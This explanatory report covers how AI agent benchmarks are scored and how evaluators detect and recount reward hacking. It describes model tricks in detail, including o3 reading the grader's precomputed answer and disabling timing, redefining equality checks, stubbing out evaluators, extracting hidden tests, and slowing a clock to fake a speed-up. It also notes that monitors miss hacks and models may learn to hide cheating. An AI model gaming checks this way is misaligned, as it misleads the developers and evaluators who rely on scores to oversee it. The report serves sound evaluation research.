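# How the treatment of suspected benchmark gaming changes measured AI capability

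## How agent benchmarks are scored and what gaming them means

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the software tasks that take a human expert about 11 hours, with attempts that involved cheating scored as failures. Scoring those attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours.

Both figures come from the same recorded attempts by the model, to which METR applied two different counting rules. A counting rule is the evaluator's decision about how successes achieved by cheating affect the score. Anyone who publishes a score for an AI agent makes this decision, even if only by counting every success. An agent here means a language model that can use tools. It runs commands, edits files or searches the web over many steps until it marks the job as finished. A benchmark is a fixed set of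 such jobs and a method for scoring them.

### From a task to a score

Each task in an agent benchmark has defined inputs and a criterion for success. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from bug reports on popular Python projects. The agent has to change the code so that the failing tests pass and the tests that already passed still do.

A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator places it inside a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives it tools, instructions and a budget of time and text. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent always tests the model and harness together. Changing the harness can change the score substantially, even when there is no question of cheating. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3*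 (2026) reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's own.

A run is one attempt at one task. An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators run each task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure that is fairly typical of careful work. METR first tries the model on a small development set to pick a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability. It then launches six independent runs for every task in a larger, separate set, about a thousand runs in all, each with a limit on time and text.

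When a run ends, a program, another model or a person grades whether it passed. Most agent benchmarks use programs because they are fast, cheap and repeatable, but programs check only what someone thought to specify. Anthropic distinguishes a run's transcript, which is everything the agent did and wrote, from its outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that checks only outcomes will catch a false claim, but it won't check how a real reservation was made. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the weakness of most agent benchmarks, whose graders confirm that files exist or that tests pass without checking whether the agent used a permitted method.

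A task's pass rate is the share of runs the grader accepts, and the simplest benchmark score is the average pass rate over all tasks. If an agent passes three of six runs on one task and all six on another, its pass rates are 50% and 100%, and its score is 75%. If a reviewer finds that one of the three passes on the first task came from cheating and recounts it as a failure, the score drops to about 67%. Some evaluators instead report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, so a single cheated success is enough to get full credit for the task. An agent that passes a task three times in four has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs and a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

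Some agent tasks are graded pass or fail, while others have a continuous score, such as how much faster the agent makes a program. METR's suite includes both kinds. In HCAST, its large collection of software tasks, many scores are pass or fail and none can exceed 1. RE-Bench, a smaller set of machine learning research problems, has continuous scores without that cap. On a pass/fail task, a cheated success raises the average as much as an honest one and looks the same in the results. A faked speed-up has no natural upper limit, so one run can dominate the average, although it also looks odd enough to attract a reviewer. If an evaluator converts a continuous score to pass or fail by setting a threshold, every fake that meets the threshold counts the same, whatever its size.

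### The 50% time horizon

A pass rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so 60% on one benchmark is not comparable to 60% on another. METR therefore expresses performance in human working time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons from a fairly small dataset of 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

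A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of human labour, not how long the model can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at shorter tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon also applies only to the kind of work in the test suite. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on reading a screen.

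The estimates are also rough. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval reflects the error from testing a limited number of tasks and runs. METR computes it under one rule for counting cheated successes, so it does not cover the chance that another evaluator would count them differently.

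METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its suite of software tasks, so the 270-hour figure for Sol cannot be taken literally. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's new suite includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

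### What counts as gaming

In the Sol evaluation, METR defined "cheating" as a model improving its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or by using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the constraints the evaluator expected. The definition covers two kinds of behaviour that call for different evidence.

A model can exploit a bug in a benchmark's software whether or not a written rule forbids it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes the clearest published cases, which come from its 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics chip. The grader was supposed to compare the kernel's output with a correct answer and time how long it ran. o3 instead wrote code that searched the running program for the answer the grader had already computed, returned that answer,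 and disabled the synchronisation that the timing depended on. The output was therefore correct, and the code appeared to take almost no time. Elsewhere, o3 redefined the equality check so that any comparison with its output came out true. On a set of programming-contest problems, it replaced the evaluator with a stub that always reported success.

A model can game a benchmark without exploiting a bug, by using a strategy the rules forbid. Someone then has to judge whether the model broke the rule as a strategy or by mistake. A RE-Bench task called Restricted MLM permits only a small subset of the operations in the PyTorch programming library. Models often used other operations, the grader often missed the violation, and the scores were high. METR left this task out of its count of reward hacking because it could not tell whether the models had learned a trick or lost track of the instructions.

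Sol's published examples both involve information that the task was meant to withhold. In one, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. In the other, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

Other evaluators define cheating differently. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it as actions that are out of scope or explicitly disallowed and that serve as a shortcut to the goal. AISI applies the label without implying an intent to deceive. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task was built, in a way that undermines the measurement. Their examples include models that crashed a server with a generic flood of traffic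 when the task was meant to test whether they could exploit a particular security flaw. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, adds that cheating in this sense depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood or should have understood the rules.

Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, require more evidence before they call something a violation. There must be a concrete exploit, a knowing choice to use it (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and an achieved or intended effect on the grade. They call a pass "unearned" if it falls short of this standard but still does not reflect the intended skill. This category separates weak grading from gaming, since graders also accept wrong or half-finished work from models that tried no trick. CAISI would count the crashed server as cheating straight away, while Luo and colleagues would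 first look for signs that the model knew it was bypassing the task.

A gamed run is one in which the model gets or seeks its score by exploiting the grader or the environment, or by using a forbidden strategy. If the grader accepts the run, it is also a gamed pass, and only gamed passes change a score when an evaluator recounts them. In one METR task, o3 repeatedly wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking, with some hesitation, but the attempts earned no credit, so there was none to remove. An unexpected solution can also be a good one. Anthropic describes a simulated flight booking in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and served the customer better than the intended answer would have, but the grader marked the solution as a failure.

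"Reward hacking", the most common name for gaming, is an imprecise term when applied to evaluations. It comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring has a loophole, training can reinforce exploiting it. METR keeps the term because it is familiar, but explains that a model gets no reward for its score in an evaluation. In METR's account, the behaviour is evidence of what the model learned in training and carried over to evaluation tasks, which probably resemble the training tasks.

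Training-data contamination and tuning by the developer can also inflate scores, but they fall outside this report's subject because they happen before the run begins. In training-data contamination, the model has already seen the benchmark's answers and may reproduce them without breaking any rule during the test. CAISI uses "solution contamination" for a model looking up the answer while it works, which is gaming. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. As for tuning, *How to game the METR plot* points out that the progress of 2025 fell between horizons of one and four hours, a range in which METR's suite then had just 14 tasks. A developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar tasks, and a reviewer who read every transcript would find no gaming.

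### Capability and propensity

Evaluators run these benchmarks mostly to learn about a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a system as having a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A propensity is something a model tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives risk aversion as an example and presents experiments in which models with similar capabilities performed differently because their propensities differed.

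A benchmark score measures capability only if the model tries to do the task. In a gamed run, the model either never tried the task the evaluator set or stopped trying at some point, so the result mixes what the model can do with what it chose to do. If the run counts as a pass, the score includes a skill that nobody observed. If it counts as a failure, the score falls because of the model's choice, and we still don't know whether it could have done the work. Gaming can take skill too, such as extracting a reference answer from a running program, but the task was meant to measure a different skill.

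AISI found no clear trend of gaming rising with capability in its cybersecurity evaluations, which makes gaming harder to correct for. Every model it checked tried to cheat some of the time, and it concluded that the details of training substantially shape the behaviour. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task also affect the rate. Changing the wording does not reliably prevent gaming, however. On one task, METR added instructions telling o3 to solve the problem in the intended way, or not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The model still planned to game the task in most runs. Misunderstanding does not fully explain this behaviour, because when METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast kernel respected the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

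The people who supplied METR's human completion times also had a reason to cheat, since METR paid more for better scores. METR knows of only one who gamed a task the way models do, though a few used simpler methods, such as starting the clock late. The hours in a time horizon therefore almost entirely reflect honest work. If the counting rule treats a gamed pass on a ten-hour task as a success, the model is credited with ten hours of work it didn't do.

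## How suspect runs are found, and how detection errors change the score

An evaluator can rescore only the gamed passes it finds. METR collects about a thousand runs per model, too many for people to read closely, so it uses automatic filters to flag suspicious runs and has reviewers judge them. Both the filters and the reviewers make mistakes, and these affect the published score.

### From a flag to a changed score

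METR looks for gaming after a model has finished its runs. Language models and a keyword search flag suspicious transcripts, and staff flag others by hand. When METR searched older runs for hacks, its search terms included "cheating", "exploit", "fast path" and "patch" (METR, 2025). Several reviewers check the flagged runs and decide on any re-scoring, and METR then uses the final scores to compute a time horizon.

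Flagging a run as suspect doesn't by itself change its score. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR re-scored a run as a failure only if the cheating was unambiguous and had made the attempt look successful. This rule protects a model from false accusations, but it also means that the higher score stands whenever reviewers are unsure whether the model cheated to pass.

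CAISI gives three reviewer models the transcript, the original grade, the intended solution and a rubric with examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, according to NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports detections with an average rating of 5 or more. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says CAISI found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewers that flagged, for example, every internet search. People can discard false alarms, but they may never see a run that no filter flagged. CAISI also looked for runs on which the reviewer models disagreed, since those pointed to unclear rules in the rubric.

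### The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max audit

In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used OpenAI's GPT-5 as a monitor, prompting it to look for cheating in 385 runs from HCAST and RE-Bench. The monitor flagged 27 runs. Reviewers read all 27 and confirmed 14 as real hacks, which METR re-scored as failures. The re-scoring affected about 4% of the runs and cut the model's estimated time horizon by roughly an hour.

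The other 13 flags were false alarms. They made up nearly half of the flagged runs, but only 3.5% of the 371 runs that METR did not class as hacks. When gaming is this rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces about as many wrong flags as right ones. If METR had automatically failed every flagged run, it could have rejected up to 13 honest passes along with the 14 hacks.

METR's reviewers read only the flagged runs, so they could not count the hacks among the other 358. To estimate how many the monitor missed, METR tested it on hacks previously observed in other models, and it caught 95% of them (its recall) at a similar false-positive threshold. If recall was also 95% on the new model, the 14 confirmed hacks imply a total of about 15, and the monitor missed at most one. If recall was 70%, the total was 20 and the monitor missed six.

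### Why known hacks may be easier to catch

A collection of known hacks leaves out any that nobody noticed. METR's MALT dataset of labelled transcripts includes 103 cases in which models hacked without being prompted to. METR found them through abnormal scores, keyword searches and some classification by models. Testing a monitor on these examples shows how well it catches hacks that similar tools have already picked up. A hack that produced an ordinary score, used none of the keywords and looked like normal engineering would probably be missing from the dataset, and the monitor would probably miss it too.

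A new model may also cheat in new ways. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) describes fixed monitors as brittle when a model does something their designers did not anticipate. METR warns that if a developer penalises a model during training whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of bad behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it.

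METR has direct evidence that different detection methods find different hacks. To look for gaming by o3, METR staff inspected RE-Bench runs with abnormally high scores, and on HCAST they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the transcripts and report suspected cheating. To compare the methods, METR applied both to a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Both methods found the same two hacks. The transcript monitor found two more, and the high-score method found one that the monitor missed.

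Together the methods found five hacks. The high-score method caught three and the monitor caught four, with two caught by both. There may have been others that both missed. A standard way to estimate the total from two overlapping searches is to multiply the numbers each found and divide by the number both found, which gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 hacks, or one still unfound. The counts are far too small for a firm estimate, and the calculation assumes that the methods miss hacks independently. If a subtle hack is hard for both to find, the true total is higher.

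METR could not detect gaming on HCAST by looking for high scores, because scores there are capped at 1 and a faked pass gets the same score as an honest one. Even on RE-Bench, this method misses hacks that don't produce a high score. When METR read every o3 run in the three groups of tasks where high scores had exposed gaming, it found far more attempts, many of which had failed. Failed attempts matter when measuring how often a model tries to cheat, but not when recalculating its score.

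### Runs that reviewers could class either way

Reviewers can disagree about a run even after reading the whole transcript. For example, o3 wrote code to read answers that did not exist. METR counted this as gaming because the habit may have come from reward hacking in training, but another reviewer could say that the agent had misunderstood what it had been given. The label affects the score if such an agent then abandons the shortcut and solves the task properly, because a reviewer who fails every run containing an attempt at gaming will count a legitimate solution as a failure.

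The agent's use of forbidden PyTorch operations in Restricted MLM is similarly ambiguous. The agent may have used them deliberately to game the task, or it may have forgotten the instruction and made an ordinary mistake that the grader did not catch. The difference matters for judging the model's honesty, but either way the run does not show that the model can do the task under the stated restriction.

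Flawed tests can also make it unclear whether an agent has gamed the benchmark. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and left the test files where the agents could read and edit them. For a few problems, the tests accepted only one of several correct answers. An agent that edits such a test to accept every correct answer has tampered with the grader, but Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that the change could be benign or even desirable.

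They also found "heuristic" solutions, which work on many inputs without solving the general problem. One kind calculates the answer for small inputs and returns a fixed value, such as zero, for all large ones. Such a solution could be an honest best effort or an attempt to exploit the tests. A GPT-5 judge classed 4.5% of runs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as strict reward hacking, but counting heuristics raised the share to 25.3%.

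Whether a run counts as gaming can also depend on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe a task that asked an agent to construct a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any input in order. The agent submitted a published network with the best known design and received full marks. The researchers classed the score as misleading because the trace showed no independent search for a design. If the benchmark had been meant to measure whether an agent can produce a good network by any means, the same submission would have been a legitimate pass.

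Clearer instructions reduce such cases. CAISI's original prompt for CVE-Bench, a set of tasks on exploiting known software vulnerabilities, told models not to look up additional details of the vulnerability. But CAISI thought it reasonable for models to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. Its new prompt allows the download but forbids looking up exploit code or detailed analyses of the vulnerability. After CAISI switched to the improved prompts, its reviewer models raised fewer false alarms, according to NIST.

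### How accurate the detectors are

MALT contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models. METR employees and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them by hand, and METR tested its monitors only on these. The monitors score each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of cheating, and METR can choose the score above which a run is flagged. A lower threshold catches more hacks but flags more honest runs. METR judged that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of honest runs during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitor caught 87% of the reward hacks.

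Monitors missed some obvious cases. In one run, an agent asked to speed up a program instead made the clock run a thousand times slower, so that the program appeared a thousand times faster. A comment in the code described the trick. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not manipulated any timers. Letting monitors read the agent's private reasoning made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking, although METR had few examples to test this on. METR suspects this is because the evidence is usually already in the code.

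To correct a score, an evaluator needs to know the share of gamed passes that a monitor catches. MALT's 87% does not quite measure this, because the dataset labels attempts whether or not they succeeded. METR also cautions that models may learn to hide their cheating better than the examples in MALT do, so the dataset may overstate a monitor's accuracy in practice.

*EvilGenie* compares a model judge with hidden tests, a common safeguard in coding benchmarks. Gabor and colleagues withheld 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, and ran them after the agent had finished. A program that has memorised the visible answers should fail these hidden tests. Across three commercial coding agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Gabor and colleagues inspected them and found seven hacks, three heuristic solutions and four honest attempts, of which three were too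 slow and one missed an edge case. The hidden tests failed to catch another three heuristic solutions, all by Anthropic's Claude Code, because the original test set covered the problem poorly.

A program that fails a hidden test is wrong even if it wasn't written to game the benchmark, so marking it as a failure makes the score more accurate. Calling it a hack, however, would be an error. Hidden tests are therefore more useful for correcting a score than for measuring how often a model games the benchmark.

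The GPT-5 judge saw only the problem and the agent's final program. Among 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, it missed two of the 12 cases of reward hacking and wrongly flagged three honest submissions. Four of these five errors involved problems with flawed tests. The judge's recall was thus 83%, and it wrongly flagged about 1% of honest submissions. Gabor and colleagues note that METR's own GPT-5 evaluation reported the same recall but a higher false-alarm rate, 4.6%, perhaps because METR's tasks are more complex. Both recall figures could be too high. In *EvilGenie*, human reviewers read mainly the submissions that at least one detector had flagged. Apart from a spot check, the researchers assumed that the rest were honest.

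Shao and colleagues built HackDetect, a detector that requires more evidence. Its judge must establish that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. They tested it on Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems whose solutions agents could sometimes find in the original papers. Among 53 hand-labelled transcripts, HackDetect caught 29 of the 38 where the agent had copied from a source, a recall of 76%. It also wrongly flagged two of the 12 where the agent had worked out the answer itself. On a separate benchmark it matched all 21 human labels, including those for runs in which an agent opened a forbidden file but did not use it.

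A detector can be right about every run it flags and still miss many hacks. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told agents to look for ways to pass terminal tasks without solving them, and a model judge classed 75% of 4,848 passing runs as hacks. A hand check of the first 49 task environments with a confirmed hack found no false positives. The check did not cover runs that the judge had called honest, so it does not measure how many hacks the judge missed.

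*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes planting loopholes in a task so that software can detect with certainty whether an agent uses them. This removes the judge's errors, but only for the planted loopholes. Stein and colleagues grouped similar transcripts and sent an agent to investigate the suspicious groups, instead of judging each run alone. On CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, they found nearly four times as many reward hacks as previous audits had. If those audits covered comparable runs, they caught little more than a quarter of the hacks.

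### The effect on a score

Suppose a model makes n runs, of which s are honest passes and h are gamed passes. The evaluator intends to count gamed passes as failures. It catches a share r of them, and it wrongly strikes out a share f of the honest passes. The published score is then

score = [s(1 − f) + h(1 − r)] / n

Suppose 100 runs include 30 honest passes and 20 gamed ones. The grader alone would give a score of 50%. If the evaluator catches 80% of the gamed passes and mistakenly flags 5% of the honest ones, and counts all of these as failures, 28.5 honest passes and 4 gamed ones remain on average. The score falls to 32.5%, still slightly above the true honest rate of 30%.

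The table applies each detector's measured error rates to the same 100 runs and counts every flagged pass as a fail, without human review. This assumes each detector would be as accurate on passing runs as it was in its own test.

| Detector and test | Recall (r) | False alarms (f) | Score (true rate 30%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's monitor in the Codex-Max audit, recall from known hacks | 95% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
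| METR's best monitor on MALT | 87% | 5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5 judge in *EvilGenie* | 83% | 1% | 33.0% |
| HackDetect on Frontier Science | 76% | 17% | 29.7% |

HackDetect has the lowest recall, but it comes close to the true rate because its errors nearly cancel. It would miss almost five gamed passes and reject five honest ones. The total can therefore be accurate even when many individual runs are misclassified. These errors would still matter if the honest passes it rejected were on harder tasks than the gamed passes it missed.

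Human review of flagged runs can move the score further from the truth. If reviewers clear every false alarm in the worked example, f falls to zero and the score rises from 32.5% to 34%. The four gamed passes that the monitor missed still count, because reviewers see only flagged runs. In a procedure like METR's, where people confirm each flag before re-scoring, the remaining detection error will usually raise the score.

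The size of the error also depends on how often a model games. Suppose a second model has the same 30 honest passes but only two gamed ones. With the original error rates and no human review, the evaluator would keep 28.5 honest passes and 0.4 gamed ones, for a score of 28.9%. The first model would appear 3.6 percentage points better, although both have the same number of honest passes. The two errors cancel when the number of gamed passes missed, h(1 − r), equals the number of honest passes wrongly rejected, sf. In this example that happens at 7.5 gamed passes, and the published score is too high above that number and too low below it. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard harness, and METR wrote that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

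An evaluator that knows r and f can calculate the number of honest passes, s. If P is the number of passes before the recount and K is the number it keeps, then s = [K − P(1 − r)] / (r − f). In the worked example this gives (32.5 − 10) / 0.75, or 30. The correction depends on an accurate recall figure. If the evaluator assumes 80% recall but catches only 60% of the gamed passes, it keeps 36.5 passes and the formula gives about 35 honest passes instead of 30.

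The formula also treats r as constant across tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run METR generated. A monitor that doesn't recognise the trick used on such a task may miss it in every run, and the error will not average out.

### What a gaming rate is a percentage of

Published gaming rates often cannot go straight into this calculation because evaluators divide by different totals. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites two such rates for Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, a total that includes attempts that earned nothing. Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved a known fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, so that rate excludes every failed run.

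One set of results can produce very different rates, depending on which total is used. The 14 hacks in the Codex-Max audit were 3.6% of all the runs the monitor read and 52% of the runs it flagged. In *EvilGenie*, 4.2% of Claude Code's submissions on problems with sound tests passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Counting only the submissions that passed the visible tests raises the rate to 8.7%. Gabor and colleagues could not tell which total Anthropic had used for similar figures about its own models, so they could not compare the results properly.

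Shao and colleagues audited 106 SWE-bench Verified transcripts that they had selected because they looked suspicious, and found hacks in 21.7% of them. Hamin and Edelman report that, in CAISI's logs for the same benchmark, models reached a successful solution by looking up newer code in at least 0.1% of cases and by gaming the grader in at least 0.2%. These rates can't be compared directly because Shao and colleagues chose suspicious transcripts. Other differences, including the models tested, may also contribute to the gap.

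Counting gamed passes as failures lowers the pass rate by their share of all runs. On Frontier Science, Shao and colleagues classed 331 of 494 passing runs (67%) as misleading. The two models they tested made 960 runs in total, so these passes were 34% of all runs, and counting them as failures would lower the combined pass rate from 51% to 17%. CAISI already reports successful cheating as a share of all logs. Its figure for CVE-Bench is 4.8%, so the same recount would lower the combined pass rate by at least 4.8 percentage points.

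## Counting a gamed run as a failure, a pass, partial credit or missing data

The recounts so far have treated each gamed pass as a failure. An evaluator can also count it as a pass, give it partial credit, or delete the run and treat it as missing data. Here n is the number of runs a model makes, s is the number of honest passes and h is the number of gamed passes, assuming for now that there are no detection errors. The table shows the result of each rule for 100 runs with 30 honest passes and 20 gamed passes.

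| Rule for a gamed pass | Score | Example | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | s / n | 30% | How often does the model complete the task as set? |
| Pass | (s + h) / n | 50% | How often does the grader accept the model's work? |
| Partial credit | (s + wh) / n | 40% at w = 0.5 | How often would the model succeed if it worked honestly? |
| Missing data | s / (n − h) | 37.5% | How often does the model succeed in the runs that remain? |

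The credit weight w is the fraction of a pass that a gamed pass earns, from 0 (a failure) to 1 (a full pass). An intermediate weight is correct for the question in the table only if it equals the honest-success share q, the proportion of gamed passes in which the model would have succeeded by doing the work. If the model would have passed 10 of the 20 gamed runs honestly, the correct weight is 0.5. Nobody observes q in the original runs, so choosing w means assuming a value for q.

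METR's standard rule is failure, and an evaluator that publishes the grader's results unchecked is using the pass rule.

A report's wording can leave the rule unclear. In June 2025, METR wrote that it excludes successful reward hacks from its reported results. This could mean deleting those runs, which gives 37.5% in the example, or scoring them 0, which gives 30%. OpenAI, summarising METR's 2025 evaluation of o3, wrote that successful hacks scored 0. *InferenceBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up a server that runs a language model, describes 11 flagged runs as "removed", but they stay in the average with the score of an unimproved server.

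### Attempts that earn nothing

Counting gamed runs as passes rather than failures raises the score by h/n, which is 20 percentage points in the example. If a model tries to cheat in 60 of 100 runs and the grader accepts only two of them, the difference is two points. If it tries in only 20 runs and the grader accepts them all, the difference is 20 points.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis et al., 2026) found many more gaming attempts than gamed passes. The benchmark has 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, and 14 models ran each task eight times. Language models reviewed all 2,912 runs, and people checked each reported exploit by hand, confirming attempts in 38 runs. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest attempt rate, at 5.3%. Thirty of the 38 runs had already scored zero. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, tried and failed to guess the random seeds that generated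 the hidden test cases. Agents that altered the grading code gained nothing, because the grader ran from its own clean copy. Setting the scores of the other eight runs to zero lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points out of 100 and did not change the rankings.

Cole and colleagues give a run zero only if the exploit reached the work that the grader scored. An agent that tries an exploit, abandons it and then does the task properly keeps its score. *Incident-Arena* (2026), in which agents repair faults in computer systems, makes a similar distinction. A judge model gives each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.3 or more marks an attempt, which includes harmless probing for solution files. A score of 0.85 or more marks an exploit, such as deliberately making a temporary recovery instead of a durable fix. The run counts as a successful exploit only if the grader also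 gave it the award.

### Why deleting gamed runs is not neutral

Deletion looks like the cautious choice, since the evaluator seems neither to reward the model for cheating nor to punish it. In fact it awards partial credit, with a weight that the evaluator never chose. Setting w to s/(n − h) in the partial-credit formula gives

(s + h × s/(n − h)) / n = s / (n − h)

which is the score after deletion. In the example, 30 of the 80 remaining runs are passes, so deleting the 20 gamed passes has the same effect as giving each of them 0.375 of a pass. The evaluator has assumed that the model would have succeeded honestly in those 20 runs as often as it did in the rest. If models game most on the tasks they find hardest, that is too generous.

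Deleting gamed runs can also remove hard tasks from the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has one easy task and one hard task, with ten runs of each. The model passes the easy task honestly eight times and fails it twice. It passes the hard task nine times by gaming and fails the tenth run. The table shows the score under each rule, both for this case and for one where the tenth hard run is also a gamed pass.

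| Rule | Nine gamed, one failed | All ten gamed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 40% | 40% |
| Pass | 85% | 90% |
| Delete, then pool all remaining runs | 73% | 80% |
| Delete, then average the two tasks | 40% | 80% |

With pooling, 11 runs remain and eight of them are passes. Ten of the 11 are on the easy task, so the evaluator is in effect giving each of the nine deleted runs on the hard task 0.73 of a pass, mostly because the model did well on the easy one. Averaging by task avoids this as long as some runs of the hard task survive. In this example one failed run survives, so the hard task scores 0% and the average is 40%, the same as under the failure rule. If the model games that run as well, no data remain for the hard task, and the average rises to 80% because it covers only the easy one.

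When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its informative long tasks, and the estimated time horizon was 71 hours. Counting the same attempts as failures reduced the estimate to about 11 hours.

Changing which tasks count does not always distort the result so much. Luo and colleagues measured the effect on a related figure, the share of a model's passed tasks on which it had cheated. On SWE-bench Pro, this share fell from 73% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (36 of 49 tasks) to 11% for Fable 5.1 (4 of 36). When a model stops cheating on a task it cannot do honestly, it fails the task, which then drops out of the count of passed tasks. Thirteen tasks dropped out, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of them. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's rate was 67%, so the change in tasks explains only about seven points of the fall.

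An evaluator that deletes gamed runs must also decide what to do with failed attempts to game the benchmark. Deleting only the gamed passes leaves the failed attempts in the data. Deleting every gamed run is more consistent but raises the score further. Suppose 30 of the model's failed runs in the first example were also attempts to cheat. Deleting these and the 20 gamed passes leaves 50 runs, of which 30 are honest passes, for a score of 60%. That is higher than the 50% the model gets when every gamed pass counts as a success.

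*Hack-Verifiable Environments* uses this broader kind of deletion for its "hack-free win rate", the probability that an agent wins a game given that it did not hack. The researchers know which games to leave out because they planted the loopholes. They present the rate as a measure of the agent's ability to solve a task without hacking. This is fair if agents hack at random, but an agent that hacks only when it is losing will have an inflated rate.

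### What partial credit can mean

Hardly any evaluators give partial credit for a gamed pass. The fraction would be arbitrary unless someone had measured how often the model succeeds without gaming, and an evaluator with that measurement could publish it directly. Fixed fractions are mainly useful for showing readers how much a score depends on how gamed passes are counted.

Some benchmarks instead give a gamed run the baseline score, which is what an agent would get for doing nothing. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent has ten hours to improve a language model by training it further. If the judge finds that the agent trained on the test data or substituted another model, the run gets the original model's score. *InferenceBench* likewise scores a flagged run as a speed-up of 1.00×, meaning no change from the baseline server. Both benchmarks still count the run as a failure, but on their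 scales doing nothing earns more than zero. A score of zero would also cause a problem in *InferenceBench* because its overall result is a geometric mean, which multiplies the averages from four scenarios together. An average of zero in one scenario would make the overall result zero, whatever the other three were.

Giving a cheating run the baseline score can rank it above an honest one. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.77× on one *InferenceBench* scenario. Since every invalid run counts as 1.00×, at least one of its valid servers must have been slower than the baseline and scored less than a flagged run would have. The same could happen in *PostTrainBench* if an agent trained the model honestly and made it worse.

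Credit for honest progress before the exploit would be closer to what people usually mean by partial credit, but it requires a task with intermediate marks. On a pass/fail task, an agent that does nine-tenths of the work before cheating has earned no credit to keep. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) would allow this kind of credit because it grades each step of a chained task and labels exploits separately from correctness. By default, the agent must complete every step for the chain to count, but the grading scheme allows for a partial-credit rule. Under such a rule, an agent that completed three of five steps and then tampered with the fourth could keep 60% of the credit.

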